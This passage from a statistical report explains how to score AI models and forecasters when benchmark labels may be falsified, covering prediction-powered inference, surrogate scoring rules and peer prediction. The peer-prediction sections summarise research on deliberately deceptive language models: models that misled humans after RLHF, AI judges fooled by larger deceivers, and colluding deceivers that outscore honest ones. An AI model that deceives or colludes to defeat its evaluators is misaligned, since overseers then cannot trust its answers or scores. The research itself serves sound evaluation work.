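The 9,600 unchecked labels still contain some information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use it. Applied to a model's score, the estimate is

agreement on all labels + (true accuracy in the sample − agreement in the sample)

The part in brackets is the average correction. It is unbiased however the labels were falsified, provided that the sample was random and stayed secret. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s, so evaluators can borrow their rules for dividing a sample among strata.

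Suppose the draw is slightly unlucky. The model is right on 376 of the 400 checked items, or 94 per cent, and agrees with 336 of their labels, or 84 per cent. The average correction is 10 points, and the estimate is 86 + 10 = 96 per cent. The true figure is 95 per cent, so the estimate is one point too high and the sample alone is one point too low.

The full correction is also less precise in general. On each checked item, the correction is +1 if the evaluator marked a right answer wrong, which happens 9.5 per cent of the time, and −1 if the evaluator marked a wrong answer right, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is zero. Its average is 0.09 and its variance, the square of its typical spread, is

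0.095 + 0.005 − 0.09² = 0.0919

The agreement on all 10,000 labels has its own small sampling error, with a variance per item of 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

√(0.0919/400 + 0.1204/10,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.6 points

This treats the checked items as separate from the 10,000. If they are part of the 10,000, and the evaluator wants only the score on those 10,000, Mozer's formula gives about 1.5 points. Both figures are worse than the 1.1 points from the sample alone, because poor labels add more noise than information. In 400 items, the model makes only about 20 mistakes, while about 40 labels need correcting, and the number of corrections varies more from one sample to the next than the number of mistakes does.

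Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the suspect labels a weight, λ:

true accuracy in the sample + λ × (agreement on all labels − agreement in the sample)

With λ = 0 this is the sample alone, and with λ = 1 it is the full correction. The best weight depends on how closely agreement tracks true accuracy from item to item, which statisticians measure by the covariance. The model is both right and marked right on 85.5 per cent of items, so the covariance is 0.855 − 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.038. For *n* checked items and *N* labels, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as the covariance divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of agreement:

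λ = 0.038 / (1.04 × 0.1204) = 0.30

The standard error falls to

√(0.0475/400 − 0.038² / (0.1204 × 416)) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points

where 0.0475 is 0.95 × 0.05 and 416 is n + n²/N.

| Estimate | Result in the unlucky sample | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample alone | 94.0% | 1.1 points |
| Full correction | 96.0% | 1.6 points |
| Best weighting | 94.6% | 0.95 points |

Checking about 130 more items would give the evaluator the same improvement. Dorner and his co-authors prove that, on a yes-or-no score, even an unlimited supply of labels no more accurate than the model helps at most as much as doubling the trusted sample. The reason is clearest when the model and the labels each err independently on 5 per cent of items. They then disagree on nearly 10 per cent, and only about half of those disagreements are the model's mistakes. The limit matters most for the newest models, which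 are the most likely to be more accurate than their labels.

In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, which can do more harm than good. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, weighting helps only if the correlation between the unverified and true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked items. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 checked items and 0.24 for 20, so the example's correlation of 0.50 is well above both. With very small samples, the simplest version of the method also understates the uncertainty. In a test on predicted protein structures, intervals calculated from 20 checked items contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time.

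Stratifying helps more than weighting alone. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 false labels fall among 2,000 items on which someone had money at stake, and the other 200 among the remaining 8,000 items. Labels in the second group are then 97.5 per cent accurate and get a weight of about 0.65. Labels in the first group are nearly useless and get a weight of 0.04. Using these separate weights and assigning 117 of the 400 checks to the first group reduces the standard error to about 0.76 points.

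The correction also has to be calculated separately for each model. Mozer shows that when two groups have different errors, a single pooled correction cancels out of the comparison between them, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the resulting bias. In the earlier example, the correction is plus 9 points for Model A and minus 9.6 for Model B, which copies the source. A shared correction would change both scores equally and leave B in first place.

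Reaching a standard error of 0.5 points would take 1,900 checks with the sample alone and about 1,500 with the best weighting. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas for sample size and warns that planners who treat the unverified labels as true will choose too small a sample.

### Learning when most of the data are false

A few hundred checks are enough to estimate one score. Estimating many quantities at once, such as the averages of a thousand different measurements, can take far more trusted items than is practical to collect. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked how much untrusted data can help. In their setting, a share α of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything, including data fabricated to hide the truth.

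When α is half or less, no method can always find the right answer, because a falsifier can copy the pattern of the genuine data and shift it, and the data then can't show which version is real. It may still be possible to narrow down the answers. Suppose 100 shops report their price increases, and 30 honest reports cluster around 20 per cent. The other 70 can form a false cluster at 8 per cent, or two at 8 and 14, but 100 reports can contain at most three separate clusters of 30, leaving at most three candidate answers. False reports scattered elsewhere don't form a cluster of that size, and false reports close to the honest ones have little effect on the answer.

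This is the idea behind *list-decodable learning*, in which an algorithm produces a short list of at most *m* answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated error ε of the truth. For an average, Charikar and his co-authors guarantee an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. If a quarter of the data is genuine, the error is about 2σ, which is coarse.

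In the *semi-verified* model, the learner also has a few verified items from the genuine distribution and uses them to choose one answer from the list. The number of verified items needed grows only with the logarithm of *m*, because each additional item makes a wrong candidate much less likely to fit them all. The chosen answer is roughly as accurate as the best one on the list.

Until recently, the best answer on the list remained coarse however much data the algorithm had. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can contain an answer of any desired accuracy when the genuine data follow a normal distribution with a known spread of 1 in every direction. The necessary length is

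L = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The length does not depend on the number of quantities, and the proof shows that no method can do with a substantially shorter list. Ignoring the constant, a quarter of genuine data and an error of 0.5 require about 2,200 candidates, while an error of 0.1 requires about 10⁸³. The number of trusted items needed to choose among them is about log L/ε², or 31 for an error of 0.5. Averaging trusted items alone would take about 4,000 to reach the same error on 1,000 quantities.

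These results show what is possible, but evaluators can't yet use them. The number of untrusted items the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. Both models also assume that the genuine items are a random sample. A falsifier who alters only the labels of the hottest days breaks this assumption, because the remaining honest labels describe only cooler days. For a single score, the trusted sample is simpler and safer.

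### Using models' answers to find bad questions

Benchmark owners rarely check a random sample, but some now use the models' answers to decide which questions to review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures a single underlying ability, models that get one question right should tend to do well on the others. A question that weak models usually get right and strong models usually get wrong breaks this pattern, so its answer key may be wrong. The main statistic is a question's average correlation with all the others, and an expert reviews the questions with the lowest values.

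The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks and had reviewers inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method was most accurate, 84 per cent of these questions had real flaws. The paper gives this figure as the maximum, although Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives it as the result for all nine. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the reviewer found 16 flawed questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before revision and the second-highest after it.

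Many of the flaws were in the marking program rather than the answer key. For example, the program marked "$7.00" wrong when the answer was $7. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all for reasons of this kind, so R1's low rank may have reflected how it wrote numbers more than its arithmetic.

The statistics work best with many different models, and Truong and his co-authors recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. The statistics also flag some sound questions that test an unusual skill. Their main weakness is that they will miss falsified labels if the strongest models have learned the source's false figures, because those models will then match the false labels more often than weak models do. The flagged questions are also not a random sample, so the share of bad labels among them can't be used to estimate the share in the whole test.

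### Letting models dispute the labels

Huang and his co-authors let models challenge the labels of their benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, under a procedure they call *audit-then-score*. A model first judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the recorded reasons for the label and changes the label if the new evidence is stronger. The model is then scored against the revised labels.

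The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly on their own, and 90.9 per cent after three rounds of auditing increasingly capable models. The extra rounds took only about a third of the total expert time. Some of the gain may have come from the specialists becoming more willing to reject claims, since most of the hidden ones were false.

In the first of these rounds, the audit corrected specialists' mistakes only where the model had been right. Specialists had got 40 hidden claims wrong that the model had got right, and they corrected 32 of them. On 23 other claims the specialist had been right and the model wrong, and the model misled the specialist on four. Both had been wrong on another 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of these.

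A model that has learned a source's false figures puts the evaluator in that last position. Its answers match the false labels, so nobody reviews them. Its answers may instead contradict true labels, and it may cite other publications that relied on the same source. Reviewing only the labels a model contradicts is also selective, like correcting only the errors that count against one country, because every accepted change raises that model's score. Even with a perfect auditor, Model B's score would rise from 98.0 to 98.2 per cent, though its true accuracy is 88.4 per cent.

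Adding more models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that accurate models are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

DeepFact-Bench has some protection against this. Experts re-audit the labels once accumulated changes exceed 5 per cent of the verdicts, because repeated revision can shift a benchmark towards the habits of the models used to challenge it. Only a model that scores higher than the current labels on the hidden claims can trigger an audit. When a source may falsify its figures, the evaluator should also have the auditor check a random sample of the labels that no model's output contradicts against evidence from outside the source.

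## Correcting scores when the error rates are known

A trusted sample gives the evaluator estimates of *e1* and *e0*, the rates at which a source records false answers. With these rates, the evaluator can also correct scores on questions that nobody has checked. This correction matters most for probability forecasts, because false outcomes change which forecast earns the best score.

### How false outcomes reward the wrong forecast

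A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One of the most widely used is the Brier score. In the version where higher is better, it is

S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the event happens and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they really believe. A *strictly proper* rule gives every other report a lower average. The Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* can expect an average of

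1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs nothing when p = q.

Suppose that a source records 30 per cent of true "yes" cases as "no" and makes no errors in the other direction. A forecaster who believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance expects the source to record "yes" 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the time. The best report is therefore 56 per cent, which scores 0.754 on average, while an honest 80 per cent scores 0.696. In general, the best report is *e0* + *J* × belief, where *J* is Youden's index. Switching to another proper rule doesn't help, because under every proper rule the forecaster expects the best score from reporting the probability of the recorded outcome.

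Paleka and colleagues showed that wrong labels can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities. They did not try to design a better scoring rule, pointing out that it would have to model the errors, which depend on how each dataset was collected. However, such a rule exists if the evaluator knows the error rates.

### The surrogate scoring rule

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted a method for training classifiers on noisy labels. Their rule replaces the score *S* with a corrected score *R*, which depends on the recorded outcome *z*:

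R(p, 1) = [(1 − e0) S(p, 1) − e1 S(p, 0)] / J

R(p, 0) = [(1 − e1) S(p, 0) − e0 S(p, 1)] / J

*S* can be any strictly proper rule. To see why this works, take an event that happened. The source records "yes" with probability 1 − e1 and "no" with probability e1, so the average corrected score is

(1 − e1) R(p, 1) + e1 R(p, 0) = [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1 e0] S(p, 1) / J = S(p, 1)

The S(p, 0) terms cancel, and the square bracket equals 1 − e1 − e0, which is *J*. The same calculation for an event that did not happen gives S(p, 0).

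In the example, a forecast of 80 per cent gets (0.96 − 0.3 × 0.36)/0.7 = 1.217 when the source records "yes" and 0.36 when it records "no". If the event happened, the average is 0.7 × 1.217 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.96, the score the forecast would get from an accurate record. For every seven such events that the source records correctly, it conceals three, and each concealed event lowers the forecaster's score by 0.6. The rule makes up for this total loss of 1.8 by adding 0.257 to the score for each of the seven recorded events. The resulting 1.217 is above the Brier maximum of 1, and corrected scores are informative only when averaged over many questions.

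The rule also works when *J* is negative, because a label that is usually wrong is informative once reversed. For questions with more than two possible answers, the evaluator needs to know how often each true answer is recorded as each of the wrong ones. Suppose a label with three possible values is right half the time and otherwise equally likely to be either wrong answer. The corrected score is then three times the score for the recorded answer, minus the scores for the other two.

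### Why weak labels need many more questions

The correction removes the bias but adds random variation. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give the variance of the corrected score for a fixed forecast as

P(z = 1) × P(z = 0) × [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]² / J²

The table applies this to forecasts of 80 per cent for events that happen 80 per cent of the time. *e0* is zero in every row.

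| e1 | J | Score if recorded "yes" | Score if recorded "no" | Questions needed to match 100 true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 314 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.86 | 0.36 | 850 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.36 | 0.36 | 4,600 |

As *J* approaches zero, the recorded outcomes depend less on the truth. The formula divides by *J*, so it magnifies the small difference that remains, and it magnifies chance variation by the same factor. When *J* is zero, the formula is undefined.

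The logarithmic score is a risky choice for *S* because it has no lower limit. With an *e1* of 0.3, a forecast of 99 per cent followed by a recorded "yes" gets a corrected score of about 1.96, although the uncorrected score never exceeds zero. The average is still right, but a few extreme forecasts can dominate it. The Brier score avoids this because it lies between 0 and 1.

### Wrong error rates

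An evaluator may assume that *e1* is 0.3 when it is really 0.4, which means the source records only 60 per cent of true "yes" cases correctly. The corrected score for an 80 per cent forecast of an event that happened then averages 0.6 × 1.217 + 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.87 instead of 0.96. If the real rate is 0.2, the average is about 1.05, which is higher than any Brier average scored against true outcomes can be. An evaluator who sees an average that high on a large test should suspect the assumed rates.

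The error in this average is the mistake in *e1*, multiplied by S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) and divided by the assumed *J*. A mistake of five percentage points shifts the average by 0.04 when *J* is 0.7 and by 0.30 when *J* is 0.1. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in any single score, and this bound grows with 1/J². It is very loose. For a mistake of 0.1 and a *J* of 0.7, the bound is about 2.4, while the single score in the example is off by only 0.14.

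An imperfect correction can still be much better than none. If the real *e1* is 0.4, a forecaster who believes 80 per cent does best by reporting 48 per cent under the uncorrected score and 69 per cent under a score corrected for an *e1* of 0.3.

### Errors that depend on the question or the forecaster

The rule assumes that the error rates are the same for every question. In the earlier example of 60 true "no" days, *e0* was 0.20 overall, but 0.80 on the 15 heavily bet days and zero on the rest. Suppose one forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent on the heavily bet days and 20 per cent on the others, while a rival gives 40 and 10 per cent. The first is more accurate, with an average score against the true answers of 0.968, compared with 0.953 for the rival. If the evaluator corrects every score with the overall rates, the averages become 0.925 and 1.081, which wrongly puts the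 rival ahead. Using separate rates for the two groups of days removes this bias.

The correction also requires the forecaster's information to be independent of the label's error, given the truth. This condition fails when a forecaster has learned which figures a source falsifies, or when a model has learned to copy the source. In the earlier test of models A and B, if the 10 per cent of false labels are spread evenly over "yes" and "no" cases, the rule corrects an agreement rate to (agreement − 0.10)/0.80. Model A's 86 per cent becomes 95 per cent, which is its true accuracy. Model B's 98 per cent becomes 110 per cent, although its true accuracy is 88.4 per cent. A score above 100 per cent is clearly wrong, but a model that copied slightly less well could get a plausible score that was just as misleading.

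A source may also change its behaviour in response to the evaluation. If it stops falsifying after an audit and the evaluator keeps using the old rates, 80 per cent forecasts for events that happened will average a corrected score of 1.217. The correction also gives anyone who wants to help a particular forecaster more reason to falsify a label. Changing a "no" to a "yes" raises the uncorrected score of an 80 per cent forecast by 0.6, but it raises the corrected score by 0.86. At a *J* of 0.1, it would raise the corrected score by 6.

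### Reporting a range of scores

An evaluator who isn't sure of the error rates can calculate the scores under every plausible set of rates. Suppose a source records "yes" for 56 of 100 questions and never records a false "yes". One forecaster gave "yes" a probability of 80 per cent on every question, and another gave it 60 per cent.

| Assumed e1 | Implied share of true "yes" | Score for 80 per cent | Score for 60 per cent |
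| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 56% | 0.696 | 0.752 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.733 | 0.764 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0.920 | 0.827 |

Given the records, *e1* cannot be above 0.44, because a higher rate would imply that more than 100 of the 100 events happened. The ranking changes at 0.2, so the evaluator mainly needs to know whether *e1* is above or below that value. A trusted sample with 160 true "yes" cases, 30 per cent of them mislabelled, would put *e1* between about 0.23 and 0.37. The forecaster who said 80 per cent is ahead throughout that range.

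The two forecasters should be compared at the same assumed rate. Over rates from 0.23 to 0.37, one forecaster's scores run from 0.796 to 0.893 and the other's from 0.785 to 0.818. No single value of *e1* puts the 60 per cent forecaster ahead, even though these ranges overlap.

When both error rates are uncertain, the highest and lowest scores occur at combinations of the rates' extreme values, provided that *J* stays above zero. The evaluator therefore needs only four calculations to find the range of possible scores, or of possible gaps between two forecasters. This range covers uncertainty about the error rates but not the additional variation from having a limited number of questions.

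### Tests on human forecasters

Researchers have tested the rule mainly on people, using another participant's answer as the unreliable label and estimating the error rates from how often participants agreed with one another. This makes the tests harder than scoring against a source whose error rates come from a trusted sample, but easier in that nobody was deliberately falsifying the labels.

Liu and Chen compared estimated and true error rates for seven groups of people who answered yes-or-no questions. Converting their figures to Youden's index shows how informative the labels were and how informative they seemed:

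| Subject | True J | Estimated J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US state capitals (three groups) | 0.24, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.42 |
| General knowledge | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Art prices (two groups) | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.18, 0.30 |

The estimate was too high in six of the seven groups and right in the other, probably because people share misconceptions and the method counts their agreement on a wrong answer as evidence of accuracy. Liu and Chen write that the estimates work reasonably well for the general knowledge questions. That assessment is too favorable, because those labels were almost useless and the method made them look moderately informative.

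The later study by Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets, including four years of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. It compared each person's surrogate score with their score against the real outcomes. The correlation was above 0.8 in nine datasets, but the surrogate scores were about 20 per cent too low. Lower scores were better, so people looked more accurate than they were. Of the people the surrogate Brier score placed in the top tenth, 40 per cent belonged there, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

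The method works less well with few forecasts. When the researchers kept only four or five per question, correlations fell, and a simpler method achieved very high correlations in more datasets. The simpler method scores people against the group's average forecast after moving that average closer to 0 or 1. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes it as another way to approximate a proper score without knowing the outcome.

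Researchers have also used the rule to award prize money. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a programme to rate the credibility of findings from about 3,000 social science papers. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe asking volunteers to forecast whether each finding would hold up if someone repeated the study. Other researchers would repeat only about 250 studies, and the results would take a year, so the team ranked the forecasters by surrogate score and awarded prizes every month. Participation rose after the prizes began. The team acknowledges that it can't tell whether it rewarded the best forecasters. Forecasts weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with prices in the team's own prediction market, but the traders came from the same pool of volunteers and may have made the same mistakes.

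### Scoring AI forecasters

Recent work on AI forecasters uses proper scoring rules without this correction. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an open-weight OpenAI model on questions made from news events, using a different proper rule for each copy. An automatic resolver determined each outcome from later evidence, and the researchers scored the forecasts directly against these outcomes. They excluded questions without a clear answer, which reduces errors but doesn't remove cases where a wrong answer looks clear.

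Even a small one-sided error rate could affect some comparisons between the models. The resolver recorded "yes" for 28.5 per cent of the 965 test questions. If it missed one true "yes" in twenty, perhaps because no news outlet covered the event, the true share would be 30 per cent. A model whose average forecast matched the recorded share would then be 1.5 points too low. That is more than the 1.3-point difference in measured calibration error (the average gap between forecasts and how often events occurred) between the models trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores. One of the sample questions asks what inflation rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics will report, so a falsified figure would not make its label wrong.

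The correction suits ForecastBench in some ways. According to *The copier line*, a forum post about the benchmark's scores, 250 of the 500 questions in each round come from databases such as ACLED. With many questions from one source, it is practical to check a sample and estimate that source's error rates. The other 250 come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the prompts for these questions include the market's earlier price. If traders expect someone to tamper with the outcome, the price will reflect this. A model that copies the price then tends to share the label's errors, so the correction could make its score less accurate.

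## Scoring when no label can be trusted

Surrogate scoring rules need the labels' error rates, which an evaluator can normally estimate from a trusted sample. Without one, the evaluator may have only a few answers to each question, any of which could be wrong. How much the evaluator can learn from them depends mostly on whether their sources make the same mistakes.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

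*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each source's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records. It starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority answer to each question. It then calculates how often each source would be wrong if that guess were right, gives more weight to the sources that look accurate, and guesses again, repeating these steps until the estimates stop changing. The usual version assumes that sources err independently given the truth. This means that if you already know the true answer, learning that one source is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong.

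A simple case shows why agreement is informative under this assumption. If a source is wrong equally often on "yes" and "no" cases, at a rate *e*, its Youden's index is J = 1 − 2e. For two such sources, A and B, with independent errors,

2 × agreement − 1 = J(A) × J(B)

Suppose A agrees with B on 74 per cent of questions and with C on 74 per cent, while B and C agree on 68 per cent. The three products are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives J(A)² = 0.64, so J(A) is 0.8 and A is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives an error rate of 20 per cent for each of B and C.

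Now suppose that B and C both copy one official record, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A still agrees with each of them on 74 per cent of questions, but B and C agree on all of them. The calculation now gives B and C an error rate of zero and raises the rate for A, the only independent source, from the correct 10 per cent to 26 per cent.

Hui and Walter (1980) proved in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two sources are enough if the evaluator can compare two groups in which the true share of "yes" cases differs. The two sources' yes-or-no answers sort each group into four cells, which gives three independent proportions per group and six in all. This matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each source and the true share in each group. The method assumes that each source has the same error rates in both groups and that the sources err independently.

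Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of infections, respectively. These estimates were close to the 3.0 and 3.3 per cent that the tests had missed among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed disease. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests, and without the confirmed cases nobody could have known that assuming it did little harm.

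Falsification can break both assumptions. In the earlier example of temperature bets, *e0* was 0.80 on heavily bet days and zero on the others, so splitting by betting volume would give two groups with very different error rates. A mirror-image solution, in which every true value is reversed and each good test becomes a bad one, also fits the data equally well, because J² is the same for 0.8 and −0.8. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, but an evaluator can't take that for granted when a source lies about most of the cases that matter.

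*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without the independence assumption or a replacement for it, the answers of any number of models are compatible with any true share of "yes" cases from 0 to 100 per cent. The models might produce the same mix of answers whether the truth is "yes" or "no". Further prompting cannot rule this out, so outside evidence is needed. If a model answers "yes" half the time, and a separate check shows that it is right on at least 90 per cent of both true "yes" and true "no" cases, the paper's bounds put the true share of "yes" cases between 44 and 56 per cent.

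### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. An answer earns credit for helping to predict what others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. The models under test are the *participants*, and another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after seeing it. The score for the second participant, the source *s*, is

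log Pr(At | As) − log Pr(At)

where *As* is the source's answer and *At* is the answer of the other participant, the target. Every participant takes both roles, and its score is the average over all the pairings in which it is the source.

Take yes-or-no questions where half the true answers are "yes", and two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. If the source says "yes", the probability that the target does too rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Using natural logarithms, the source gets ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 if the target agrees and ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 if it doesn't. If the target is honest and the expert expects honesty from both, the source's average depends on its strategy:

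| Source's strategy | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Report its own answer | 0.22 |
| Always say "yes" | −0.26 |
| Report the opposite of its own answer | −0.75 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium when all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. If everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by doing anything else. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score, but another may give the same score. If both models in the example always reverse their answers and the expert knows it, each still averages a score of 0.22.

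A second theorem allows beliefs to differ. Honesty is approximately optimal if there are many participants and experts, their beliefs are drawn independently from one population, and those beliefs differ only by a limited amount.

### What peer prediction achieved in experiments

Qiu and colleagues first tested the score as a training signal. They collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy afterwards. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and one copy was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters.

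The researchers then made an 8B model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers, and tried to undo the damage by training it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The same training worked less well when an AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 instead, even when the judge was a 7B model about fifty times the size of the expert.

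They also compared how well peer prediction and model judges distinguish honest from deceptive answers. The participants were models of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges ranged from 0.135 to 7 billion. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participant was more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers think this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so its prediction depends heavily on the source's answer. A helpful answer therefore improves the prediction more, and a misleading one worsens it more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

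The advantage disappears when the expert is strong. In a test of whether scores track the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert but −0.16 with a 7B expert. A 7B judge reached 0.24, the best result of any method, so an evaluator with a capable judge that isn't being fooled may do better to use it. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across categories also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Official statistics resemble general knowledge more than mathematics, because a model has to remember a figure and can't derive it.

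The main limitation Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is collusion, because their theorems cover only a participant that deviates alone. In one test with four participants and a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. Results were better with a 0.36B expert, although they were mixed with three deceivers. The training experiment had three honest participants and one deceiver, so it did not test this weakness. The deceivers also had instructions only to give convincing false answers, not to agree on the same ones, and participants who all repeat one official figure would be harder to catch.

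### When every model has learned the same falsehood

Suppose a statistics office falsifies 10 per cent of its yes-or-no records, spread evenly over "yes" and "no", and half of all the recorded answers are "yes". Several models have memorized the records. Their answers predict each other perfectly, so each model scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 on every question, including the falsified ones. A model that always answers truthfully agrees with the others on only 90 per cent of questions. Even if the expert has learned exactly how often they agree, the truthful model averages 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and it scores −1.61 on each falsified record. Training the truthful model on these scores would teach it to repeat the false records.

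The equilibrium theorem can still hold here, because honesty in the theorem means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. If a model has come to believe that Argentine inflation was 8 per cent, then "8 per cent" is its honest answer, and the theorem correctly implies that giving it is rewarded. But the informal idea behind the method, that answers predict one another because they all reflect the truth, no longer holds. The theorem for differing beliefs doesn't help either. It calls for a larger pool, but if the whole population learned from the same publications, a larger pool contains more copies of the falsehood.

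The theorem assumes that each participant has one private answer per question. A model that knows the official figure is wrong but repeats it anyway breaks this assumption, because it has two answers, its own estimate and the published number. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses this situation using the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see its length, and students who all grade by length will agree perfectly. Models can agree in the same way by all repeating the official figure. The paper proves that no general scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward.

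Gao and colleagues propose instead that a trusted grader mark some of the essays, with students rewarded for matching those marks and paid a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful reading takes a student effort worth $1 and raises the chance of matching the trusted grader from 50 to 90 per cent, and a match pays $10. Careful reading is then worth the effort if the trusted grader marks more than a quarter of the essays, since 0.25 × 0.4 × $10 = $1. Other students' grades don't affect the reward, so students gain nothing by colluding. Gao and colleagues also prove that this method needs fewer trusted marks than combining trusted marks with peer prediction, under a condition met by every applicable peer prediction scheme they knew of.

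Models share many mistakes in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Using models from different developers may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When the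 researchers used a second method to read the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

### Choosing forecasters by their peer scores

Peer scores can also identify good forecasters before any question has been settled. The method in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* ranks people by how their forecasts compare with everyone else's across many questions. For each question, it combines the forecasts of the ten highest-ranked people who answered, or of the top tenth if that is more. One version takes a plain average. Another converts each probability *p* to ln(p/(1 − p)), averages the results, doubles the average and converts it back. The doubling is meant to correct plain averages, which tend to be too cautious, and it turns forecasts of 70 and 80 per cent into a combined forecast of 90 per cent.

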